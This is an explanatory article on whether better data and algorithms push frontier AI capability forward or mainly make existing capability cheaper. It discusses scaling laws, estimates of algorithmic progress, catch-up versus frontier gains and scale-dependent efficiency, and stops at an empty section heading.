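# Do better training data and compute efficiency raise frontier AI capability, or mainly make existing capability cheaper?

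## What an efficiency gain is and what it can change

An efficiency gain in AI is an improvement in training methods or data that lets a developer train a system to a given level of ability with less computation. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Cheaper chips account for part of that fall and better algorithms for the rest. A developer can use an efficiency gain to train the same system for less money or to train a better system on the same budget. This choice affects how soon others can copy the best systems and how much forecasts of more general AI should depend on the supply of chips.

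### Basic terms

Most of the evidence concerns large language models. A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training adjusts the billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, as Pilz and colleagues note. Training begins with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of data. The developer then trains it further for useful behaviour, reasoning and tool use, which is called post-training. Running the finished model is called inference and has its own costs. The frontier is the highest capability that any AI system has reached at a given date.

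A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a score. Models tend to solve nearly all of a benchmark within a year or two, after which it no longer separates good models from better ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, therefore combines 41 benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It estimates how hard each benchmark is from the results of models that have taken several of them, and models that do well on harder benchmarks score higher. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* fixes the scale by convention, setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, at its medium setting, at 150. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index in September 2026 with 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

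The time horizon, from the evaluation organisation METR, is a different kind of measure. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 percent time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks that an AI agent is predicted to complete successfully half the time. METR pays skilled people to do the tasks, times them, and fits a curve relating each agent's success to those times. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent works on them. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

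### What a tenfold gain does to a scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from the resources that went into training it. The error in question is usually the loss, which is high when the model assigns low probability to the token that actually comes next. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, trained models of many sizes on images, video, captioned pictures and generated mathematics problems, and found the same form each time. The loss is a constant plus a term that shrinks as compute grows. The constant, or irreducible loss, estimates the randomness in the data that no model could predict. What remains is the reducible loss:

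reducible loss = a × C^(−α)

where C is training compute, a is a constant and α is an exponent that sets how fast the loss falls.

Suppose a new method makes each operation worth ten of the old ones. A run of C operations then reaches the reducible loss that previously took 10 × C operations. That loss is a × (10C)^(−α), which is the old value times 10^(−α). With α = 0.05 that factor is 0.89, so the reducible loss falls by about 11 percent. Researchers call the factor of ten the compute-equivalent gain, and the product of this gain and training compute the effective compute. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP with a tenfold gain has an effective compute of 10²⁶ FLOP.

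The size of the fall depends heavily on α. Henighan and colleagues give 0.048 for text, using results from GPT-3. For images the exponent runs from 0.10 to 0.19, depending on resolution and encoding, and for mathematics it is 0.17. A tenfold gain therefore removes about 10 percent of the loss in text, 21 to 35 percent of the reducible loss in images and 32 percent in mathematics. The text figure is not quite comparable with the others because it describes the whole loss. Even the largest language models of the time gave no usable estimate of the irreducible part. The text exponent is therefore probably too low. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder* (2026), which studies models trained on both text and images, varied the assumed irreducible loss and found that a lower value reduces every fitted exponent. With an assumed irreducible loss close to zero, it still obtained 0.073 for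 text and 0.144 for the mixed data.

At α = 0.05, halving the reducible loss would take about a million times more compute. But even an 11 percent fall can matter, because loss is a poor guide to what a model can do. Henighan and colleagues retrained their image models to classify photographs and found that classification kept improving with model size even where the original loss had nearly flattened out. Pilz and colleagues therefore distinguish performance, which is a hard metric such as loss, from capabilities, which are the problems a model can solve. Capabilities can appear abruptly, as in their example of three-digit addition.

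### Access and performance

In *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) asked what happens when systems need less data to learn. They wrote f(d) for the performance a system reaches with d units of training data, and assumed that more data always helps but eventually helps less and less. In one of their models, better data has the same effect as multiplying the amount of data by a constant a greater than 1, so performance becomes f(a × d). Since f always rises, the same amount of data now gives higher performance, which they called the performance effect. If f has no jumps, some smaller amount of data also gives the old performance. They called this the access effect because people with little data can now reach a level of performance that they couldn't before.

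On a graph with data on the horizontal axis and performance on the vertical axis, the improvement moves the curve to the left. The access effect is the horizontal distance between the old and new curves, and the performance effect is the vertical distance. As long as the curve is still climbing, the two effects occur together.

In a different model in the same paper, an improvement acts like a fixed quantity of extra data, f(d + c), as when a developer adds simulated examples to real ones. An extra million examples doubles a dataset of a million but adds only 0.1% to a dataset of a billion. Both effects still exist for everybody, but they are tiny for a developer with the larger dataset.

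Pilz and colleagues applied the two effects to money instead of data. In their version, hardware prices determine how many operations a dollar buys, and algorithms determine how much performance those operations produce, so an improvement in either improves the combined curve from dollars to performance. Software progress is the part of this improvement that remains when inputs are measured in FLOP instead of dollars. It is the fall over time in the training compute needed for a given capability, due to better algorithms and better data together.

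The two effects come in different units, and this can make the access effect look much the larger. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, model capability as

capability = k × log(compute) + b

where k is the return to extra compute and b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. A gain of factor g divides the compute needed for a fixed capability by g. At fixed compute it adds only k × log(g) to capability. From three generations of Meta's Llama models they estimate k at 0.168 on average, with natural logarithms and on the paper's own scale, which the published index stretches. A tenfold gain is then worth 0.39 units, or about 70 percent of the 0.56 units between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 at its high setting. So "90 percent cheaper" and "most of the way from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5" can describe one and the same improvement. The individual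 Llama generations give values of k from 0.12 to 0.20, which puts the tenfold gain anywhere between 0.28 and 0.46 units.

Ho and colleagues also tried to measure each direction separately. They estimated how fast training compute fell among models of similar capability, and how fast capability rose among models of similar compute. The median estimates were about a tenfold reduction in compute per year and a capability gain of about 0.4 units per year, close to what the formula predicts for a single shift. This is weak confirmation, because the individual estimates ranged from twofold to 400-fold for compute and from 0.1 to 1.6 units for capability, and they call the method quite unreliable.

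### An example with three developers

Suppose a small developer has 10²⁴ FLOP for its largest training run, a middle developer has 10²⁵ and a large one has 10²⁶. Some capability, such as finding a certain kind of software flaw, needs 10²⁶ FLOP with current methods, so only the large developer has that capability. Then all three adopt a method that gives a tenfold efficiency gain.

| Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Effective compute after the gain | Effective compute after a second tenfold gain |
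|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ |
| Middle | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ |
| Large | 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ | 10²⁸ |

The middle developer now reaches the capability, and the small developer will reach it after another gain of the same size. The large developer now has the equivalent of 10²⁷ FLOP, which nobody had before. The same gain therefore makes the software-flaw capability cheaper and more widespread while also moving the frontier, so anyone who tracks only that capability will miss the frontier's movement. The developers' ranking doesn't change, and each still has ten times as much compute as the next smaller one.

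How much the large developer benefits from its lead depends on the task. Classifiers passed 99 percent accuracy on handwritten digits in the early 2000s. Pilz and colleagues use this example to show that when performance is near its ceiling, further efficiency gains hardly help the leader, while smaller developers continue to catch up. If a capability appears only above some threshold, the leader may be the only one to have it for a time.

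Like their model, the example also assumes that each developer's spending stays constant, that everyone gets the improvement at once, and that nobody uses a model someone else has trained. In practice, the largest developers have raised their spending faster than others and publish less about their methods than they used to, both of which widen the gap. Some of them also release their models' trained parameters, so anyone can run those models without any efficiency gain.

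### Three questions that evidence can answer

Whether better data and algorithms raise capability or mainly make it cheaper is too coarse a question to settle by measurement, because on the simple model they always do both. Researchers can test three narrower ones:

1. Does the gain hold at the largest scale?
2. Do leading developers spend the savings on stronger models?
3. Does the gain open abilities that more compute with the old method would not have reached?

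The table assumes a tenfold gain at every level of compute, but the gain may vary with scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain as a function f(C), where the new method needs C/f(C) operations to match the old method with C operations. If f is constant, the curve moves sideways without changing shape. If f shrinks as C grows, small developers benefit and the frontier barely moves. If f grows with C, the largest developers benefit most.

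Researchers can observe the access effect directly, but they usually have to extrapolate to estimate the performance effect at the frontier. In the example, the middle developer's success depends on the gain at 10²⁶ FLOP, where the old method has been run and can be compared with the new one. The large developer's advance depends on the gain at 10²⁷ FLOP, where nobody has trained the old method. Small-scale results do not always carry over to larger runs, and Anson Ho's essay for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), cites Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, on the many innovations that look promising in small runs but disappoint in large ones.

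Companies choose whether to put the savings from an efficiency gain into better models. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, illustrated this choice in January 2025 with a "compute multiplier" of two, which lets a developer reach 40 percent on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million, or 60 percent for $50 million instead of $100 million. He claimed that the savings "end up entirely devoted to training smarter models" because more intelligent systems are so valuable. He also told ChinaTalk that spending on better models had grown faster than costs had fallen. But Amodei runs one of the companies concerned, and "entirely" is a strong word. Individual models also don't always fit his account. Epoch AI reported in September 2025 that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it focused on scaling up post-training on a smaller model. GPT-5 was still more capable,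 so a developer can use less compute on a training run and advance the frontier with the same model.

The question about new abilities is the hardest to test. Distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can improve efficiency without adding new abilities. Ho points out in the Epoch AI essay that if a developer has never trained anything above 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation moves the curve to the left but does not raise capability at 10²⁵, because the gain comes from a larger model that already exists. In the three-developer example, only the small and middle developers could use such a gain.

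At the opposite extreme, a new method may pass a level at which the old one stalls. Pilz and colleagues describe the possibility that a fixed training set and model design eventually yield all the information they hold about a task, after which more compute does not help. If different data or a different design gets past that point, no amount of extra compute would let the old method match the new one, so the compute-equivalent gain has no finite value. In the ordinary case, between these extremes, a gain takes the large developer to a level that the old method would also have reached with 10²⁷ FLOP. The ability is still new to the world, and the developer reaches it without waiting for ten times as many chips.

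## How fast the compute needed for a given ability falls

In the three-developer example, each tenfold gain brings the software-flaw capability within reach of the next smaller developer. A tenfold gain takes about two years if software progress cuts the compute requirement threefold a year, one year if it cuts it tenfold, and less than seven months if it cuts it sixtyfold. Published estimates span this range, partly because the data are noisy and partly because the estimates measure different things.

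### Following one level of ability

The more direct method tracks the least training compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability. The analyst chooses a score and lists every model at or above it, with its release date and estimated training compute. The analyst then keeps only the models that used less compute than every earlier one on the list. The slope of a line through these models, with compute on a logarithmic scale, gives how fast the required compute falls each year. The analyst repeats this for other scores and combines the results.

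MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) applies this method to models from 2023 to 2025. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. The paper uses compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and sets a threshold at every fifth point on the index. The median result across thresholds is a 16-fold fall in compute per year. An average weighted toward the thresholds the author trusts most is 57-fold, which the title rounds to 60.

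The individual thresholds range from about twofold to about 30,000-fold a year. The highest figure is for a score of 45, where the whole line covers less than seven months. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach that score, in February 2025, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed about a week later with far less estimated compute. A week of algorithmic progress is unlikely to explain that difference. Ho and colleagues give a more extreme case in their benchmark paper. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the compute. Taken literally, a fivefold gain in a month compounds to 5¹², or about 240 million-fold, per year.

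To check the steep rates, MIRI compared two models from Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Seven and a half months later, Qwen3-30B-A3B did better with 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, an 11-fold reduction, or about 47-fold a year. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers and wrote about seven times as many tokens on the index, so the extra compute needed to run it offsets some of the saving in training.

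### Fitting a formula to many models

The alternative is to fit one formula to all the models at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, started from a scaling law with separate terms for model size and data:

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model, and D is the amount of training data. A, B, α and β are constants to estimate. They then assumed that each year of software progress has the same effect as multiplying N and D by fixed factors. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the equivalent increase in compute is the product of the two factors. If a year of progress were worth 1.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the data, it would be worth 2.7 times the compute.

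They fitted this to about 231 models from 2012 to 2023, using each model's loss on WikiText and Penn Treebank, two standard collections of text. The compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold fall per year (interval 1.8 to 6.3), which later work usually rounds to threefold. With updated data, the interval widens to 1.5-fold to 64-fold, according to Anson Ho's 2026 essay for Epoch AI. The estimate covers only pre-training, and the method can't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better data.

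The 2025 benchmark paper by Ho and colleagues replaces loss with capability, k × log(compute) + b. The calculation has three steps:

1. Take the average k of the three Llama generations, 0.168. Each generation used one recipe at several sizes, so software quality stays constant within it.
2. Subtract k × log(compute) from every model's score. The remainder is b, the model's software quality.
3. Measure how fast b rises among the models that led in capability, leaving out those known to be distilled. It rose by 0.297 a year.

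A rise of 0.297 in b offsets a fall of 0.297 / 0.168 = 1.77 in the natural logarithm of compute. Since e^1.77 is about 5.9, the compute needed for a given ability falls about sixfold a year.

This result depends heavily on k. Estimates of k from the first two Llama generations give fivefold and fourfold, while Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold, and the confidence intervals together run from 1 to 50. A low k raises the estimate in two ways, because more of the improvement is attributed to software and each unit of improvement is equivalent to more compute. Ho and colleagues don't know why Llama 3.1 has such a low k. They also tried estimating k from all models with known compute, which gave 2.7-fold, and running a single regression on compute and date, which gave 20-fold.

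### Simple comparisons and best guesses

Anson Ho's essay for Epoch AI makes a much simpler comparison. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, but does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. To turn this into a yearly rate, Ho estimates how much compute the older methods would have needed to reach the newer score, using the relation between pre-training compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's non-reasoning GPT models.

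The models are about five years apart, so the yearly rate is the fifth root of the total gain. If the answer is 32 times GPT-3's compute, the rate is twofold a year, and if it is about 3,100 times, the rate is fivefold. Ho's estimate of two- to fivefold a year therefore leaves about a hundredfold uncertainty about the total gain.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical essay from February 2026, covers a longer period. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, a small open training project, matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 for $73, compared with about $43,000 for the original, a 600-fold saving in seven years. The essay suggests that cheaper hardware could account for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, more efficient use of the chips for 2.5 and better data for 8. Only the algorithms and data reduce the number of operations needed, so software progress would be 40-fold,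 or about 1.7-fold a year. This breakdown is a guess by someone who admits to having no experience training language models. But even if the whole 600-fold saving came from software, the rate would be only 2.5-fold a year.

The same essay questions Dario Amodei's 2025 guess of about fourfold a year. Suppose a company buys more chips and its utilisation, the share of the chips' peak speed that it actually uses, drops from 60 to 40 percent. Its engineers then bring utilisation back to 60 percent. Counting that recovery as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, while also counting the new chips in full, would count the same improvement twice. Whether Amodei did this is speculation. Counting the FLOP actually performed avoids the problem.

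After reviewing the literature, Ho guessed that software progress is around tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2- to 50-fold. His guess is meant to count all training compute, including post-training. The MIRI analysis gives a guess of 20-fold for catch-up over the following year, with an 80 percent interval of 2- to 200-fold.

| Estimate | Models covered | Method | Yearly fall in compute | Range |
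|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023, pre-training only | Formula | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× (95% interval) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 2023–2025 | Formula | 6× | 1–50× across Llama generations |
| MIRI, 2025 | 2023–2025 | Fixed level | 16× (median) or 57× (weighted) | 2–30,000× across thresholds |
| Anson Ho for Epoch AI, 2026 | Review of earlier estimates | Judgement | 10× | 2–50× (80% interval) |

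### Catching up and moving ahead

MIRI's figure is high partly because it measures catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. Frontier progress is how much more capable the largest training runs make models with new software than they would have with old software. Researchers can directly observe only catch-up progress.

MIRI gives reasons why catch-up may be faster. Later developers can distil the first model to reach the ability. They also know the goal is achievable, and the methods may have leaked or been published. If the first model used compute wastefully, the later savings also look larger.

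The two quantities can also differ without any copying. Anson Ho's *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) compares the extra compute that 2020 algorithms need to match 2024 performance with the compute that 2024 algorithms save in matching 2020 performance. As multiples, these are equal if the gain is the same at every scale. But suppose that 2024 methods need 10²² FLOP to do what 2020 methods did with 10²³, while 2020 methods would need 10²⁷ FLOP to do what 2024 methods do with 10²⁵. The gain at the frontier is then a hundredfold, and the tenfold saving on the older capability understates it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports some gains that grow with compute in this way.

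A high catch-up rate is therefore mainly evidence for the access effect. At 60-fold a year, a capability that took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP last year takes 10²⁴ FLOP now, so many more developers have enough compute to train a model with it. Concluding that the leader's next model also gets a 60-fold efficiency gain would require evidence that the same methods work in the largest training runs and don't depend on an existing stronger model.

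The sixfold estimate comes closer to measuring the frontier because it tracks leading models and excludes those known to be distilled. On the same scale, the best available capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, and software alone would have added about 0.3 of that at constant compute. Software would therefore account for roughly half of the frontier's gains since 2023, though the paper's range of 0.1 to 0.5 units means the share could be from a fifth to nine tenths. According to the paper, developers rarely disclose distillation, so some distilled models may remain in the data. OpenAI's o3, for example, may have learned partly from GPT-4.5.

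For the earlier period, Ho and colleagues (2024) attributed 60 to 95 percent of the performance gains to larger models and datasets, and the rest to algorithms. Between 2014 and 2023, the compute used for training grew about a million-fold, while their fitted rate implies a 22,000-fold gain from software. They did not observe even a 10,000-fold gain in their data, so the 22,000-fold figure is an extrapolation. They also measured performance by loss instead of benchmark scores and left out post-training, where many of the later improvements took place.

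### Where the estimates could go wrong

The fixed-level method is sensitive to the level chosen. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a study of image recognition, found that this choice could change the estimated pace by around a factor of ten. If the level is easy, early models need only a little more compute to reach it, so algorithms seem to matter less. If it is hard, early models might need almost unlimited compute, so algorithms seem to explain nearly all the progress.

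A critic of the MIRI analysis argued that two inefficient models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, drove its result. Many people believe their developers used huge amounts of compute to make up for weaker algorithms. If so, these models were easy for later models to match, and catching up with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google would be slower. When MIRI's author reran the analysis without the two models, the weighted figure fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic conceded that the original claim was wrong, but noted that dropping one or two models still changed the weighted average considerably.

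The rerun can't fix gaps in the data. OpenAI's o1 would have been the first model to reach Grok 3's level, plausibly with less compute, but it was left out because it had no good compute estimate. Including it would have made that line less steep. Errors in the compute figures can also distort the result, because a model whose compute is underestimated automatically counts as a record-setter. An early version of the MIRI analysis gave about 200-fold a year until its author corrected the figures for a couple of such models. Using only the compute estimates that Epoch AI rates as confident gives a median of 13-fold a year and a weighted average of 47-fold. These checks support the general finding of rapid catch-up more strongly than any particular number.

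The formula method has a different weakness. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objected that the 2024 study treats software quality as depending only on the date, as if every developer had equally good software in a given year. He simplified its formula to data alone and added the missing term:

log(loss) = log(B) − β × log(D) − γ × t − β × ε

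Here t is time in years, γ is the yearly improvement, and ε is how far a developer's software is above or below the average for its year. The rate of software progress is γ / β. If developers with better software also use more data, leaving out ε makes the estimate of β too high and the estimated rate of progress too low, because some of the benefit of better software is attributed to data. If developers with better software use less data, the estimate of β is too low and the estimated rate is too high. Whitfill finds both cases plausible. A company with strong engineers may be good at both algorithms and gathering data, but a company that is already ahead may have little reason to pay for more data.

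Experiments that held the algorithms fixed put β at about 0.37, while the 2024 study's fit gave about 0.04. On a first pass, that would make the study's estimate of the continuous growth rate nine times too high. A 2.7-fold yearly gain is a continuous rate of about 1.0, and a ninth of that is 0.11, or only 12 percent a year. Whitfill stresses that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons, and the 2024 study attributed the difference to the scale of the models in its data. He also ran simulations using the study's dataset sizes and dates. When true progress was 45 percent a year, the fit gave 16.5 percent if the correlation between software quality and data was 0.5, and 93 percent if it was −0.5. The exact size of these errors depends on how much he assumed software quality varies between developers.

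The benchmark paper avoids part of this problem by estimating k within model families that share a recipe, but this leaves only 12 models, all from Meta. Whitfill prefers to address the problem with experiments in which researchers assign compute or algorithms at random. Ho and Whitfill argue for such experiments in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.

Developers may also train their models to do well on particular benchmarks, which would raise scores more than real ability. Ho and colleagues looked for this by comparing recent benchmarks on which leading developers had published results with recent ones on which they had not. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the published group, but random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large. By their formula, 0.12 units corresponds to about a factor of two in compute, which is small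 compared with a sixfold fall every year. The fixed-level method is more vulnerable to this problem, because a small model with an inflated score sets a new record.

The largest gap in these estimates is post-training. Developers publish little about how much compute it uses, so most estimates count only pre-training compute, even when the benchmark scores reflect both stages. If post-training takes a growing share of the total, these estimates overstate progress. MIRI's author thinks post-training compute was below 10 percent of pre-training compute for most models in the analysis, though Grok 4 used much more. The 2024 study leaves out both the compute used in post-training and the gains from it, so it understates progress. The main published rate for post-training alone is Anthropic's informal estimate of threefold a year. Multiplying that by the threefold rate for pre-training gives ninefold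 a year, close to Ho's best guess. But Anthropic gave no reasoning for its number, so the agreement is weak evidence.

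## Algorithmic gains that grow with scale

Some algorithmic innovations have an advantage over older methods that grows with training compute. Most estimates of software progress instead use a single multiplier, as if a better method helped a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP equally.

### Why a gain can depend on scale

Suppose the old method has a reducible loss of a × C^(−α) and the new one b × C^(−β). Take an old-method run of C operations and let C′ be the number of operations the new method needs to reach the same loss:

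b × C′^(−β) = a × C^(−α)

Solving for C′ and dividing C by it gives the compute-equivalent gain:

gain = C / C′ = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

If the two exponents are equal, C drops out and the gain is constant, so the two methods form parallel lines on logarithmic axes. If β is larger than α, the new method's line is steeper and the gain grows with compute. With α = 0.04 and β = 0.05, the power of C is 1 − 0.04/0.05 = 0.2, so a thousandfold rise in compute multiplies the gain by 1000^0.2, or about 4. If β is smaller than α, the gain shrinks as compute grows.

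A method with a steeper line can perform worse than the old one at small scale. If the new method in this example matches the old one at 10²⁰ FLOP, it needs four times as much compute to match an old-method run of 10¹⁷ FLOP, but only a quarter as much to match one of 10²³ FLOP. A developer who tested it only in small runs would probably discard it.

The formula fixes the old method's budget, so it measures the access effect. Fixing the new method's budget instead gives a ratio that grows faster with compute, as C^(β/α − 1). In the example, the exponent is 0.25, so a thousandfold rise in compute multiplies the gain by 5.6 instead of 4.

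### Many small changes

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tries to trace past efficiency gains to particular innovations. Gundlach and colleagues started with a small modern version (3.6 million parameters) of the Transformer, the network design introduced in 2017 and used in today's language models. They replaced one component at a time with an older alternative, retuned the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment), and measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

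| Change to the Transformer | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling a layer's inputs instead of its outputs | 1.87× |
| Newer rule for adjusting parameters (AdamW instead of SGD) | 1.67× |
| Newer way of marking word positions (rotary instead of sinusoidal) | 1.44× |
| Newer function inside each layer (SwiGLU instead of GeLU) | 1.17× |
| Different schedules for lowering the learning rate | under 1.05× |

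Multiplying such gains overstates their joint effect. If the gains multiplied, a "retro" Transformer with four older components would have needed 3.55 times as much compute as the modern one. It needed only 1.33 times as much according to the fitted curves, or 2.7 times according to individual training runs. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would run worse than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Removing one component from a modern system therefore exaggerates that component's contribution.

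All the tested changes together, including the move to the Transformer, gave a 7.9-fold gain at this scale, although multiplying their separate gains gives 21.7. Rough estimates from other studies for mixture-of-experts networks, better tokenization and better data raise the total to about 76-fold, far below the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues implies.

A later experiment with more compute also found modest gains from model design. Patel and Han's *pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) compared published training recipes from GPT-2 (2019) to OLMo-2 (2025). At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the changes to the models and their training settings gave a 3.7-fold gain on a set of fairly easy benchmarks.

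### One change with a steeper curve

Before the Transformer, leading language models used long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which read one token at a time and carry information forward in a memory of fixed size. Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers of up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of up to 20.5 million on the same web text. They tuned the learning rate separately for each design, subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9, and fitted a power law to the best results at each level of compute.

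The fitted exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the retro Transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. Most of the change in slope therefore came from the move from LSTMs to Transformers, with little from later refinements. The modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as efficient at a stricter threshold of 2.5. Extending the curves to the compute budgets of 2017 gives an efficiency gain of about 77-fold.

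*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) attributes the Transformer's better exponent to its use of long contexts, citing earlier work by Kaplan and colleagues. If that is the cause, these experiments may understate the difference, because they used sequences of only 128 tokens.

### Splitting a budget between model and data

The second scale-dependent change was in how developers spent their compute, rather than in the network's design. Training compute (C) is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so increasing one on a fixed budget means reducing the other. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended increasing N in proportion to C^0.73 and D in proportion to C^0.27. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that N and D should grow at about the same rate, an approach known as Chinchilla scaling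 after their model. Later work traced the error in Kaplan's recommendation to the small size of the models used, an incomplete count of their parameters and a fixed warm-up period at the start of training.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain instead of measuring it. They assumed the Chinchilla loss formula was correct and worked out what a developer would lose by following Kaplan's advice. With 10²³ FLOP, their formulas give a Kaplan-style model about 220 billion parameters and 75 billion tokens, and a Chinchilla-style model 15 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens.

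As compute grows, the Kaplan-style model has increasingly too little data. At large scale its reducible loss falls roughly as C^(−0.076), compared with C^(−0.154) under Chinchilla scaling. The gain formula then gives an exponent of 1 − 0.076/0.154 = 0.51, so the gain grows roughly with the square root of compute. The gain is negligible at 10¹⁹ FLOP, so small experiments would hardly have revealed the mistake, but it reaches 1.8-fold at 10²¹ and about 7-fold at 10²³.

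### The total by 2023

To estimate the total gain by 2023, Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models that year:

- The move from LSTMs to Kaplan-style Transformers gives 352-fold.
- The change to Chinchilla scaling gives 3.7-fold.
- The remaining improvements, including a twofold gain assumed for expert networks, give 2.6-fold.

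Together these multiply to a gain of about 3,360-fold. The paper attributes 88 percent of that gain to the first two, measured on a logarithmic scale because the factors multiply. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain is only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement the paper attributes to a decade of better hardware under Moore's law.

The 3,360-fold figure applies at the newer method's budget. On the paper's rounded coefficients, an LSTM would need about 1,400 times as much compute to match a retro Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, close to the 1,309-fold gain the paper reports for its two scale-dependent steps. But when the Transformer has to match an LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute saving is only about 230-fold. The same two curves thus give a much larger multiple for advancing the frontier than for matching older capability with less compute.

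This favours large developers. In the earlier example, three developers had 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. Suppose they all switch to a method that raises the exponent from 0.04 to 0.05. If the small developer's gain is tenfold, the middle developer's is about 18-fold and the large developer's about 32-fold. The large developer's lead over the small one in effective compute then grows from 100-fold to 316-fold.

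The small developer still needs only 100 times as much actual compute to catch up, because it can use the new method too. But its reducible loss is now 26 percent higher than the large developer's, up from 20 percent before the switch.

### Why the baseline matters

When a gain depends on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which older method serves as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern Transformers with expert networks, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year, while their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at the assumed twofold. The method doesn't change during the series, so the growth over LSTMs comes only from using it at larger scales.

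*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a simpler version. Suppose Transformers beat LSTMs by some factor at the scale of 2018 and by ten times that factor at the scale of 2025. A method that assigns progress to calendar years would record a further tenfold algorithmic improvement, even if every developer kept using the 2018 algorithm.

This may explain much of the 22,000-fold estimate, which covers models from before and after the arrival of the Transformer. It explains less of the fast catch-up rates that MIRI found for 2023 to 2025. Leading developers already used Transformers and knew about Chinchilla scaling by then, so neither change can account for much of the later fall in compute. Writing for Epoch AI, Anson Ho notes that capabilities recently improved over a year in which training compute grew little, and argues that improved data probably explains this better than scale-dependent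 algorithms do.

### How reliable the extrapolation is

Ho also objects that the paper extrapolates its curves across about five orders of magnitude, and that scale dependence might itself change with scale. Over that range, a small error in slope becomes a large error in the total gain. In a sensitivity test, Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25 percent in each direction. The total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold when they kept the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, and from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold when they didn't. In every case the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain, so their importance is much better supported than the 3,360-fold estimate.

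The total is within a factor of 6.5 of the earlier 22,000-fold estimate. This is weak confirmation because the earlier estimate was itself an extrapolation.

The LSTM slope is also open to doubt because researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. Better settings might make the LSTM curve steeper and reduce the gap. For the Chinchilla step, many developers never disclosed how they split their budgets, so nobody knows how many followed Kaplan's advice.

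The experiments also cover only a few innovations. They don't test training data, expert networks or post-training, and the paper's coverage stops in 2023. Its measure misses some useful changes, such as those that let a large run finish without failing. Patel and Han argue that better model design was valuable mainly because it made larger amounts of compute usable. A ratio fitted to small, stable runs won't capture that benefit.

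### Mixture-of-experts models

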